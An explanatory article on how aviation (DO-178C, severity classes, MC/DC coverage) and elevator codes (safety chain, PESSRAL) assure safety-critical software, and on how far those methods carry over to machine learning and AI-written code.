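# Safety-critical software in aircraft and elevators, and whether its safety methods transfer to AI

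## What safety engineers try to show about software

Safety-critical software is software that can contribute to death or injury if it misbehaves. Many modern airliners are fly-by-wire, meaning that the pilots' controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. In an elevator (here always the passenger lift in a building), software controls when the car moves and when the doors open, and in newer designs it also performs protective functions that switches and relays used to perform. Both industries had safety rules before they had computers, and both have had to settle what counts as a good reason to trust a program. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009), a review article in a computing journal, gives the general standard that a rational person trusts a system only on evidence that its benefits far outweigh its risks.

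### Hazards, and two ways to fail

Software can hurt people only through the equipment it controls, so engineers look for danger in the whole system. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident if it coincides with the worst conditions in the surroundings. An elevator car moving with its doors open is a hazard even when nobody is standing in the doorway. American aviation law follows the same reasoning. As *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and it examines software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane.

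Failures are either random or systematic. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on safety at work, attributes random failures, such as a burnt-out relay contact or a cracked sensor, to wear and tear. Engineers can measure the rate of random failures by, for example, running a thousand relays for a year and counting how many fail. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, the design or the code, and it recurs whenever the inputs or conditions that trigger it recur. Software has only systematic failures, because its instructions do not wear out. A program that gave a right answer yesterday will give it again tomorrow from the same inputs and the same internal state, but sooner or later a combination will occur that nobody considered.

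Carrying a spare does not protect against a software flaw that the spare shares with the original. If two relays each fail once in a thousand demands, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands, but three computers running the same flawed program fail together every time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is not limited to software. In the talk *Safety expertise matters more than you might think*, NASA engineer Graydon (2023) gives two examples. In 1989, debris from one engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of United Airlines flight 232. In 2020, a rudder oscillation at touchdown disabled all three flight control computers of an Airbus A330.

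Designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random hardware failures, according to an overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), a standards body. As systems became complex, designers also had to address mistakes. The overview cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery, which put the primary cause in the specification in 44 percent of cases, in design and implementation in 15 percent, and in installation in 6 percent. In roughly two-thirds of the incidents, then, the primary fault was present before the system entered service. The sample is small, but the large share for specification matches what aviation engineers report.

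Safety engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the system as built meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that those requirements are the right ones for safety in the real world. They separate the two because a program can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous if a requirement is wrong.

### Eight steps, with an autopilot

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have both spent decades on assuring critical systems, break the traditional process into eight steps. Their running example is an autopilot in altitude-hold mode, and some details below add to it.

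1. Engineers describe the environment: the aircraft and how it responds, the weather, the crew, and the sensors along with the ways and the frequency with which they fail. Ice can block the port through which an altimeter senses outside pressure, and that fact belongs here.
2. They write the system requirements as effects on the world. The autopilot keeps the aircraft within, say, 50 metres of the altitude the pilot selected. How it does so comes later.
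3. In hazard analysis they search the environment and the requirements together for circumstances that could lead to harm. One is a nose-down movement that nobody commanded. Another is an autopilot that holds altitude faithfully while the aircraft loses speed, until the wings stall. Nothing has broken in the second case.
4. They write safety requirements, which constrain the behaviour and limit the rate of failure. The autopilot may not pitch the nose down beyond a set angle, it must let go below a set speed, and no single fault may lead to a catastrophe.
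5. They validate these requirements, checking that every hazard has an answer. Answers breed hazards of their own: a fire-suppression system can itself fail, and an autopilot that lets go at low speed hands the aircraft to pilots who may not be ready. The loop runs until the list stops changing.
6. They specify how the system will work: which sensors it reads, how it compares them, what formula turns an altitude error into a movement of the tail control surface. Anyone who notices a new danger here sends it back up, and step 5 reopens.
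7. They build the system and verify it by reviewing the code, analysing it with tools and testing it. They may also add a guard, a simple component that watches the main one as it runs and, in this example, blocks any pitch command beyond the limit.
8. They assemble a safety case, an argument with evidence that all of this suffices, and somebody decides on the strength of it whether the aircraft may fly.

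Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure in step 7, although the methods used there are slow, expensive and, in their words, "quite elementary". They attribute all modern aircraft failures to step 5, and through it to the four steps before. Taken literally, this is too broad, since metal fatigue and volcanic ash have also caused aircraft failures. As a claim about software, it agrees with Graydon, though neither source gives a count. She finds that in accidents the software usually did what its specification required, and that where the specification was wrong, the problem was often in how faults were handled. In one of her examples, a Boeing 777's fault-management logic put an accelerometer with a known fault back into service.

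Validation is hard because testing compares a system with its requirements, so if nobody wrote a requirement, there is nothing to test against. Hazard analysis guides analysts in listing, piece by piece, what might go wrong, but as Graydon observes, they may miss what they do not know to look for. Aviation has filled many of these gaps by learning from its accidents and near misses.

### How severity sets the rigour

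Some faults deserve more effort than others. For airliners, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure effects into five classes and allows a different probability for each.

| Class | Typical effect | Upper limit, average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
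| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure is one occurrence in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years of nonstop flight to fly that long. The figure comes from a rough calculation British regulators made around the Concorde programme, which the FAA describes in an appendix. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Then they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred distinct catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each.

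In the United States, the 10⁻⁹ figure reached flight computers in the mid-1970s, when NASA was studying fuel-saving airliners too unstable to fly without computer control. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2020 column by engineers with experience of such systems, recounts that the FAA first wanted the controls to be as reliable as the wings, meaning they should never fail. Nobody could design to that requirement, so in May 1974 the agency sent NASA a one-page memo containing the figure.

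The target applies to each failure condition separately, averaged over all aircraft of a type. Suppose a thousand aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, or 90 million hours in all. A condition exactly at the limit then has about a 9 percent chance of ever occurring, which fits the FAA's verbal version of the target, "not anticipated to occur" in the life of the whole fleet. A hundred such conditions would produce about nine catastrophes. The FAA therefore says that its values are not goals for the accident rate. It also forbids any single failure from being catastrophic, however improbable, and does not accept a low calculated probability if experience shows that the event can happen.

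The probabilities apply only to causes that engineers can control statistically, which excludes programming mistakes. The FAA counts a mistake in requirements, design or implementation as an "error", which may cause a failure but is not itself one. Exhaustive tests can find the errors in simple equipment, but complex equipment has too many states for anyone to list and test. For complex equipment, the agency instead accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct mistakes. This work is more demanding the worse the consequences of a failure would be, and aviation grades it in design assurance levels, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, down to E.

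Graydon describes a pronounced split among engineers over the rule against single failures. Some think the rule also covers single errors, and many of them conclude that redundant computers must differ in design. Others reply that different designs are not always necessary or even helpful. A more basic objection to relying on a careful process is that it gives only indirect evidence about the product. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* argues that developers should produce direct evidence of dependability, because their claim then no longer relies on whether the prescribed practices work.

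For industry on the ground, the general standard IEC 61508 starts instead from safety functions, each of which must do a particular protective job. The IEC gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Engineers estimate the risk without the function and decide what risk society will tolerate. The function must then provide whatever part of the reduction other measures don't. If a fatal accident would otherwise happen about once in ten years, a function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 makes it about once in 800 years. The size of the cut determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, of which elevators use the first three. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* reports that the standard suggests 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for SIL 4 functions in continuous use. This is close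 to aviation's figure. As in aviation, these rates are for random hardware failures, and both industries rely on disciplined work to guard against mistakes.

### Stopping and carrying on

Unlike an aircraft in flight, an elevator can stop when something goes wrong. Its brake clamps when the power goes off, so a controller that detects trouble only needs to cut the power. The passengers may be stuck between floors, but they are safe from a fall. Engineers call this stopped condition a safe state. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* defines a safety function as one meant to achieve or maintain a safe state. Stopping does little for people in a burning building, and it depends entirely on a brake that holds.

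An aircraft at cruising height cannot make itself safe by stopping. Its fly-by-wire controls must work for the whole flight, so they have to be designed to detect a fault, keep its effects away from the control surfaces and continue with whatever still works. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* places cars between aircraft and systems that can stop immediately, because after a fault a car needs its controls only until it has pulled off the road. The automatic landing systems of the early 1970s also had to work only briefly, for the few minutes of approach and touchdown, but no single fault could be allowed to disable them during that time.

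The altitude-hold autopilot is also in between. It can safely disconnect if the pilots notice and take over. The safety argument therefore depends partly on the pilots, and the FAA considers it infeasible at present to assign probabilities to their errors. Specialists instead judge, sometimes using a simulator, whether the crew will recognise the warning and have time to act.

Having a safe state also reduces how much software has to be trustworthy. The protective part of an elevator system only has to detect a few dangerous conditions and cut the power, so it can be small even if the program that assigns cars to floors is large and full of mistakes. Without such a state, much of the complicated software in flight control has to be correct.

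### What machine learning changes

In the software discussed so far, someone has written the behaviour down, so an engineer can point to the line of code that limits the autopilot's pitch command and name the requirement it serves. In machine learning, developers choose a model with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. A neural network that finds runways in camera images has code too, but the code only multiplies and adds. What the network recognises depends on the trained numbers, and none of them corresponds to a particular requirement. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written from a technology regulator's point of view, notes that such a system can behave wrongly even if its implementation has no bugs, and that tests of it are only as good as their coverage of the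 data and the uses.

Developers often turn to machine learning because nobody can specify the task. It is easy to require that a system find the runway whenever one is in view, but nobody knows how to define a runway in terms of pixels. Graydon gives the example of a Japanese ramen chain's logo, which looked enough like a wrong-way sign to confuse the vision system in Honda cars. A road simulation would have revealed this problem only if somebody had thought to include the ramen shops. Like any other systematic failure, the mistake does not come from wear, and cars with the same network are liable to repeat it at the same shop.

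Bloomfield and Rushby place the difficulty in steps 6 and 7 of the eight, specification and verification, because engineers do not understand in detail how a learned component works. General-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and software agents, also make steps 1 to 5 harder, because their developers do not know where people will use them. Verification, step 7, is the step that aviation has done well for decades. With a learned component, engineers lose much of that strength and still face the older problem of finding the right requirements.

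## DO-178C: how software in an airliner is approved

Aviation's main rulebook for verifying software is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, an American standards body, wrote it with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which publishes the same text as ED-12C. The series began in 1982. Version B, a complete rewrite, came out in 1992, and a joint committee finished version C in 2011. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) reports that the committee wanted to modernise the text "without raising the bar" for compliance. Most of the evidence on how well the standard works concerns version B, but the two versions are similar enough that it is also relevant to version C.

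Regulators accept DO-178C as one way of showing that software meets the airworthiness rules, but it is not a law. A company may use another method if it can persuade regulators to accept it. A company that chooses DO-178C has to satisfy every objective for its software's level, according to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

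### From a hazard to a software level

Engineers determine the level before DO-178C applies, in a sequence described in *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024). They first list what the aircraft must do and allocate each function to a system. Using a guideline called ARP4761A, they then work out how each function could fail and put each failure into one of the five severity classes. A companion guideline, ARP4754B, covers the design of the system, including which parts need a backup or a monitor and which design assurance level (DAL) each part gets. DO-178C applies once the system engineers give the software team a set of requirements.

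In this invented example, the altitude-hold autopilot must disconnect when the aircraft gets too slow. If this function fails, the autopilot might stay connected and keep pulling the nose up until the wings stall. It might also disconnect for no reason, which gives the crew extra work, or disconnect without a warning, so that nobody is flying the aircraft for some seconds. If the analysts judge the stall to be catastrophic because the crew could not recover in time close to the ground, software that could cause it belongs in Level A. The engineers might be able to justify a lower level for the autopilot if a separate device also protected the aircraft against stalling.

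The same program can need different levels depending on where it is used. Luettig and colleagues assess a system that recognises which lamps are connected to an aircraft's electronics. If the system detects no lamps, the cabin lighting stays off, which has no safety effect because the emergency lights are bright enough. The same failure in the emergency lighting is hazardous. A wrong detection can be worse, since driving another device as if it were a lamp could start a fire. Luettig and colleagues place the cabin lighting at Level D and the emergency lighting at Level A.

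DO-178C contains no check on whether software has been assigned the right level. *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study that reconstructs the reasoning behind the standard, points out that if safety engineers mistakenly assign Level D to software that could cause a catastrophe, the developers can follow the standard perfectly and still be more likely to miss a critical error (Holloway and Graydon, 2018).

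### From requirements to code, and back

The software team first turns the system requirements into high-level requirements, which state what the program must do. For the autopilot, one might be: "If the autopilot is on, and either the airspeed is below 130 knots or the two airspeed sensors differ by more than 10 knots, command a disconnection and sound the warning within 0.2 seconds." The team then writes low-level requirements, which give programmers enough detail to write the code, such as which stored values to compare, in what order and how often.

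Tests come from the requirements too. Some cover normal operation. For example, the tester sets the airspeed to 131 knots, then 130, then 129, and checks that the autopilot disengages at the right speed. Others, which DO-178C calls robustness tests, feed the program abnormal inputs, such as a negative airspeed or data from a sensor that has stopped updating. Some tests have to run on the computer used in the aircraft, since a program can behave differently on different hardware.

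Throughout this work, the team keeps records that link each requirement to the requirements below it, to the code and to the tests. Engineers call this traceability. A reviewer can start from a requirement and check that the code implements it and a test covers it, or start from a line of code and look for the requirement it serves. A line that serves no requirement may be left over from an older version or belong to a feature that nobody asked for, and it could do something unexpected in flight.

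Some requirements have no parent because designers add them during development. Suppose airspeed readings flicker, and a designer decides that the program should ignore any drop lasting less than half a second. Because no system requirement covers this filter, it is a "derived requirement" under DO-178C. The developers must report it to the safety engineers, who may notice that the filter delays the disconnection beyond the 0.2 seconds allowed. Holloway and Graydon treat this feedback as essential to the standard's logic, because without it a software team could introduce a hazard that no safety specialist saw.

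The team must also control versions, so that the program loaded into the aircraft is the one the testers approved. A test result is of little use if nobody knows which version of the program passed. The team must also log each problem and track it until someone resolves it.

### The objectives at each level

DO-178C states its requirements as objectives, such as "Source Code complies with low-level requirements". Level E has no objectives, and the number rises with each level up to Level A. The standard also requires independence for some objectives, which for verification means that someone other than the person who wrote an item must check it.

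| Worst effect of a software error | Level | Objectives | More than the level below | Needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 26 | 26 | 2 |
| Major | C | 62 | 36 | 5 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 7 | 18 |
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 2 | 30 |

Sources agree on the totals but not on the last column. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5, which is three more at every level. Its counts probably include the standard's three objectives about liaison with the regulator, which apply from Level A to Level D. The lower figures fit better with Holloway and Graydon, who list 13 verification objectives that need independence at Level B. Adding the five quality assurance objectives gives 18, which matches the lower figure for that level.

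The largest step is from Level D to Level C. At Level D, the team has to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, but largely doesn't have to examine how the program works inside. At Level C, reviewers also examine the low-level requirements, the software's structure and the source code. Level B adds seven objectives: three on whether the design suits the computer it will run on, three on whether engineers can verify the requirements and code, and one on test coverage. Level A adds only two objectives. One is a stricter coverage measure, and the other is a check on any machine code that does not correspond to the source code, since a compiler can insert extra instructions. A bigger change is that Level A requires a second person to check the work for twelve more objectives. Holloway and Graydon conclude that Levels A and B require the software to have the same properties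 and differ only in how confident people can be in the evidence.

Verification takes up much of the standard. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists ten tables of objectives, and five of them cover verification.

### Why software gets no failure rate

Rapita's table also has a column of failure rates, with 10⁻⁹ next to Level A. This common way of presenting the levels is misleading because the 10⁻⁹ limit excludes programming mistakes. Level A means that a team has met 71 objectives, which does not establish a probability of failure, and DO-178C does not provide one.

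Daniels and Tudor note that DO-178C rejects statistical failure rates for software, while the software part of IEC 61508, a standard used in other industries, accepts them. They trace the demand for such rates partly to reliability engineers, whose methods need a figure for every component of a system. But nobody knows how often a careful team leaves mistakes behind or how often flights will trigger them, and testing cannot measure a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

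The standard sets objectives rather than prescribing methods, such as a particular programming language or a fixed list of tests, because methods change. Holloway and Graydon found that the activities it describes are only suggestions, which an applicant may replace if the regulator agrees. The committee's instructions, which Pothon reproduces, were to keep the objectives independent of technology. Setting objectives has let a standard from the early 1990s accommodate new tools without a rewrite, but it also leaves more to the judgment of individual assessors. Applicants report that assessors differ, and Holloway and Graydon suspect this is partly because the standard rarely explains what an objective is for.

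### Modified condition/decision coverage

During testing, engineers measure how much of the program the tests have run. If some code has never run, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may be unnecessary.

At Level C, tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own.

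The autopilot must disconnect if it is on (A) and either the aircraft is too slow (B) or the airspeed sensors disagree (C). These three conditions have eight combinations of true and false, and testing four of them is enough for MC/DC.

| A: autopilot on | B: too slow | C: sensors disagree | Disconnect? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
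| Yes | No | No | No | 3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | |
| No | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| No | No | Yes | No | |
| No | No | No | No | |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in whether the autopilot is on, and the result changes, so A independently affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for low speed, and tests 2 and 3 for the disagreement between sensors. The tool vendor LDRA explains that MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

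The weaker measure at Level B would require only two tests here, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. A program that mistakenly used "A and B and C" or "A or B or C" would pass both. The four MC/DC tests catch both mistakes. The first program fails to disconnect the autopilot in test 1, and the second tries to disconnect it in test 4 although it is off.

The four tests do not catch every mistake, even in a rule this small. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". The faulty program passes all four tests, and the tests still achieve full MC/DC on it. It goes wrong only when the autopilot is off and the sensors disagree, when it sounds a disconnection warning to a pilot who is flying by hand. Replacing test 4 with the combination "no, no, yes" would expose the mistake and still give full coverage. Whether tests with full coverage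 find a mistake therefore depends on which tests are chosen, and a tester who works from the requirement is more likely to choose well than one who only tries to raise the coverage figure.

MC/DC also cannot detect a wrong number. If the code compares the airspeed with 103 knots instead of 130, tests at 90 and 200 knots will make the condition true and false, as MC/DC requires. A test at 129 knots, taken from the requirement, would reveal the mistake. Coverage also cannot reveal a condition that everybody forgot, such as ice blocking both sensors so that they agree on the same wrong speed. It is even less useful for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on trained numbers and hardly at all on decisions in the code.

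Developers have long complained about the cost. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey of the aviation software industry in which many said that MC/DC was difficult and its cost exorbitant. It attributes some of the difficulty to a shortage of explanations. A more recent article in Aerospace Testing International, by the head of a company that sells safety-critical software, says that verification at Level A often takes more effort than writing the code, and names MC/DC as a main cause. Both sources give industry impressions rather than audited costs. The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) also calls the cost of highly dependable software "often exorbitant", but it is describing projects in general. Firm figures for the cost per line of code or per level are much harder to find.

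### Models, proofs and tools

The committee avoided naming technologies in DO-178C's main text and covered particular techniques in supplements. When a project uses one of these techniques, the supplement for that technique adds, changes or removes objectives. DO-331 covers model-based development, DO-332 covers object-oriented programming, and DO-333 covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of software.

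Under DO-331, engineers can express requirements as a diagram that a computer can execute, and a tool can generate code from the diagram. They may check the diagram partly by running simulations. According to Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, they then have to show that the simulation cases, procedures and results are correct. A mistake in the diagram will also pass into the generated code, so comparing the two won't reveal it. Engineers therefore need separate requirements to check the diagram against.

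A proof can cover more inputs than testers could ever try one by one. Under DO-333, a team might prove that the autopilot commands a disconnection for every airspeed below 130 knots, or that the program never divides by zero. The proof applies to a mathematical description of the software, so the team must also show that the description matches the program and the machine it runs on. DO-333 still requires some testing alongside the proofs.

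DO-330 covers the tools developers use. According to Pothon, it is a separate document because its guidance stands on its own and could also serve makers of cars, spacecraft or medical devices. A tool needs qualification, meaning evidence that it does its job reliably, if developers use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step and nobody verifies its output. AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?* quotes the same condition from version B. Compilers usually don't need qualification because testers check the machine code they produce, but a code generator does if nobody reviews its output.

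The amount of evidence required for a tool depends on the software's level and on what the tool could do wrong. DO-330 requires more evidence for a code generator than for a tool that measures test coverage, because the generator can put a mistake into the aircraft's software. The coverage tool can only hide a mistake, by reporting that tests ran code they missed.

### Code written by AI

These rules suggest how to treat code written by AI. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI tools in aviation companies. A tool may need no qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on its outputs in safety-related work without such verification, it needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. The paper is about AI tools in general and does not single out programming.

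For programming, this means that an unqualified language model could write an autopilot's disconnection logic, as long as engineers then met every verification objective for Level A. Reviewers would have to trace the code to its requirements, and testers would have to run the same tests as for any other code. DO-178C also relies on checks of what human programmers produce, and does not certify the programmers themselves.

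Much depends on the words "fully" and "independently". If one model writes both the code and the tests, it may misread a requirement the same way twice, and the faulty code will pass. This is a common-cause failure, and a second model with similar training might make the same mistake. If a company instead lets a model review the code and accepts its verdict without checking, the model is a tool whose output nobody verifies, so it needs qualification. To qualify a tool, a company must define what the tool has to do and provide evidence that it does it. That is feasible for a program that records which lines have run, but very hard for a language model whose answer may change with the wording of the question.

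Using a model to write code may also save less work than it appears to. If verification at Level A already takes more effort than writing the code, a model that only writes code reduces the smaller part of the work. It could even make verification harder by producing more code than reviewers can read attentively. EASA warns that people may trust AI outputs too much, and this seems likely when a tired reviewer has a thousand plausible lines to approve.

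### The safety record

The strongest evidence for the standard is that airliners have flown for decades with very few accidents involving software. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, writes that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had ascribed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software failure. He calls this "a comforting and surprising result". Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar claim about verification and refer to extensive historical experience and "much data", but they give no dataset.

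Daniels relies largely on a public compendium of computer-related aircraft incidents kept by Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety. In a mailing-list message, *A small taste of what we're up against*, Daniels (2018) says that he had earlier listed 15 incidents in which software played a part, and that most came from faulty requirements. He suspects there are others the public does not know about. He also listed the loss of an Airbus A330 in 1994, which does not count against his claim because it happened on a test flight.

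The claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, killing two people and destroying the aircraft. The software had delayed the braking systems because the conditions it used to detect a landing had not yet been met. Daniels cites the accident as a case where the program correctly carried out requirements that turned out to be unsafe, so by his definition the software did not fail. By the same definition, it did not fail in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes either. Three days before the first of them, he had repeated the claim for a fleet of 25,000 on the mailing list. His definition is a fair way to judge DO-178C, whose purpose is to make software match its requirements, but passengers are also at risk from software that correctly carries out unsafe requirements.

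There are other explanations for the good record. Martyn (2018), replying to Daniels on the mailing list, points to economic incentives for aviation companies to go far beyond what standards require, and to aircraft designs that can withstand the failure of individual parts. Pilots also step in when systems fail. Daniels mentions a Boeing 777 that pitched unexpectedly after a sensor unit failed. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that the industry has depended on automation less than it supposed, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails.

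Few direct measurements of the software exist. Daniels cites one from a 2003 article by Andy German on the software of the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. German used static analysis, in which tools examine code without running it, and found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B. Even code in the best programming language he compared had one anomaly in every 250 lines. An anomaly need not be dangerous, and similar rates are not very surprising because the two levels share almost all their objectives. But the result suggests that the extra work at Level A, including MC/DC, may increase people's confidence in the software more than it reduces the number of faults.

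Daniels proposes an experiment to find out. One team would take existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, and verify it to Level D. Another would verify it to Level C and then do the additional work for B and A. The researchers would compare the number of defects found at each stage with the effort spent. He thinks a study of in-service data would be better in principle, but doubts that such data exists or that companies would release it.

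### Whether meeting the objectives makes software safe

Graydon and Holloway, both of NASA, raise further doubts in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, which grew out of a 2014 workshop on how to assess such standards. They find little compelling evidence that standards for safety-critical software work. They call the argument from history unconvincing because careful developers might comply with a standard and produce safe software without the standard being what made it safe. Some workshop participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared.

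They add that nobody has measured the correlation itself. Many systems fly too few hours to show how often very rare failures happen, the standard has gone through several versions, and some assessors are said to be more lenient than others. Even if the standard worked well in the past, it might work less well for software that is more complex, connected or autonomous. DO-178C's objectives concern things such as whether someone reviewed the requirements and how much of the code the tests covered, and none of them directly measures safety or even correctness.

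Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, judged that the standard seems effective, probably because its rules are based on experience and people apply them diligently. He also partly credited safety culture and conservatism, which no standard can guarantee, and worried that outsourcing could erode them.

*Explicate '78*, by the same two NASA researchers who raised the objection, answers part of it. They went through DO-178C level by level and wrote out its implicit argument. At Level D, the core argument is that the software is acceptably safe because its high-level requirements correctly express what the system needs from it and the finished program meets those requirements. Correct software can still be dangerous, so this argument assumes that a separate safety process has supplied requirements covering everything needed for safety, and reviews any derived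 requirements that the developers add. Holloway and Graydon think that some critics of DO-178C have overlooked this assumption, which the standard does little to make clear.

So the argument from the objectives to safety is coherent, but it is weak on why a given set of objectives should be enough. Pothon says that a supporting document, DO-248C, now contains a rationale for each objective. In many cases, though, Holloway and Graydon found no explanation there of why the objectives together justify the conclusion, and could write only that meeting them is sufficient for that level. They recall that the committee members agreed that nearly every objective was needed but often disagreed about why, and disagreed even more about which levels each should apply to.

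This makes it risky to change the standard. Daniels warns that people who want to cut costs could remove something important, because nobody knows which parts make the standard effective. Applying the standard to a new technology raises the same problem. If engineers cannot meet an objective for a neural network, they need to know what the objective was meant to prevent before they can propose a substitute.

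The FAA and NASA have supported work on an alternative in which applicants argue for three "overarching properties", which Luettig and colleagues describe as intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means that the defined behaviour is what people actually want. Correctness means that the implementation matches that behaviour under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the implementation beyond the defined behaviour does no unacceptable harm. Applicants would choose their own evidence but would have to explain why it establishes the three properties, which DO-178C leaves out. Regulators would have to judge each argument on its merits.

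## Elevator codes: the safety chain and the software that replaces it

Elevators carried passengers for generations before they had computers, and most of their passenger protections are still mechanical. Software was first used in the electrical protections, and elevator codes have allowed it one function at a time. These codes specify how reliable each protective function must be and list technical measures its design must include, whereas DO-178C sets standards for the work of developing the software.

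### Ropes, brake, safety gear and buffers

In the most common design, steel ropes run from the car over a grooved wheel and down to a counterweight, and a motor turns the wheel. The counterweight balances the car plus part of its rated load, so a nearly empty car is lighter than the counterweight and would rise if the brake didn't hold it. Springs press the brake shut, and an electromagnet has to pull it open before the car can move.

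If the car descends too fast anyway, an overspeed governor triggers the safety gear, a set of wedges on the car. In the classic version, a separate rope attached to the car spins a wheel, which locks above a set speed and grips the rope. The tug on the rope pulls the wedges against the guide rails. The safety gear needs no electricity and holds the car even if every suspension rope has broken. Elisha Otis invented it in 1853, and the industry grew quickly once the public trusted the safety gear, according to Elevator World's *Lifts in the New Millennium*, a 2022 conference paper by the certification specialist Elena Mauro. At the bottom of the shaft, buffers made of springs or oil-filled cylinders absorb the energy of a car that overruns the lowest floor. Newer codes add protection against a car that speeds upwards or leaves a floor with its doors open.

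Engineers can test these parts directly. Part 2 of ISO's *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods* (2026), the newest international standard, sets out the tests. For safety gear that brakes gradually and is designed for a single mass, testers let a mass equal to that of a loaded car fall freely four times. The average braking force in each test must be within 25 percent of the overall average. A door lock must work through a million cycles, then withstand a steady force for five minutes, and a shock. Software doesn't wear or bend as these parts do, so such tests don't suit it.

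### The safety chain

The electrical layer is the safety chain, a set of switches wired in series. The switches are at the landing doors and the car door, on the governor and the safety gear, at the ends of the car's travel, and at the stop buttons that mechanics use in the pit and on the car roof. Current through the chain keeps the contactors closed, which are heavy relays that feed the motor and the brake's electromagnet. When any switch opens, the current stops and the contactors open. The motor and the electromagnet lose power, and the springs close the brake.

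A broken wire, a loose terminal or a power cut interrupts the current just as an open door does, so these faults also stop the car. Engineers call a design fail-safe if its faults lead to a safe state. The dangerous fault in a safety chain is an unwanted connection that lets current flow around an open switch. Mechanics sometimes add such a connection on purpose. Damage can also cause one, and part 1 of ISO's 2026 standard newly requires designers to consider a short circuit between neighbouring wires in the car's travelling cable.

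A switch can only be open or closed, but elevators often need more detailed rules. When passengers get on, the ropes stretch and the car sinks slightly, so it has to creep back to floor level with its doors open. The circuit must then ignore the door switches, but only while the car is close to the floor and moving slowly. Software handles such conditions well. It can also save space, because the buffers can be shorter if a monitor reliably checks that the car is slowing down near the end of the shaft. *PESS, PESSRAL, and PESSRAE*, by Liftinstituut, a Dutch body that certifies elevators and their parts, recounts that large manufacturers such as Kone, Otis and Schindler first used software for speed limiters and for bridging the door switches.

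### How software entered the codes

Before the 1980s, simple relays carried out the logic of industrial safety systems, and many engineers doubted that programmable controllers could replace them. *Functional safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists their reasons. They found relay circuits easier to understand and check. Software faults could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered them, and because programs were easier to change, people might introduce new faults by accident. Methods for developing safety-critical software were also immature. The industry tried to address these problems with the first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998.

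European elevator rules followed in 2005, when CEN's *Safety rules for the construction and installation of lifts* (2005) amended EN 81-1, the standard for electric elevators, to allow software in safety circuits. The 1998 edition had already allowed electronic components there. The committee named a device that runs such software a "programmable electronic system in safety related applications for lifts", or PESSRAL.

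The amendment consists largely of tables of measures, some of which apply to every device. A separate timer, called a watchdog, must react if the program hangs. The device must check its program memory whenever it starts. Nobody may be able to change the code remotely, and the system may not be able to change it by itself, which would exclude a program that keeps learning in service. Other measures depend on the safety integrity level (SIL). At SIL 1, a device may have a single channel that tests itself, and it must detect most memory errors before the elevator's next trip. At SIL 2, it must detect them in time to bring the car to a safe state. SIL 3 requires two channels, each able to stop the car if the other fails.

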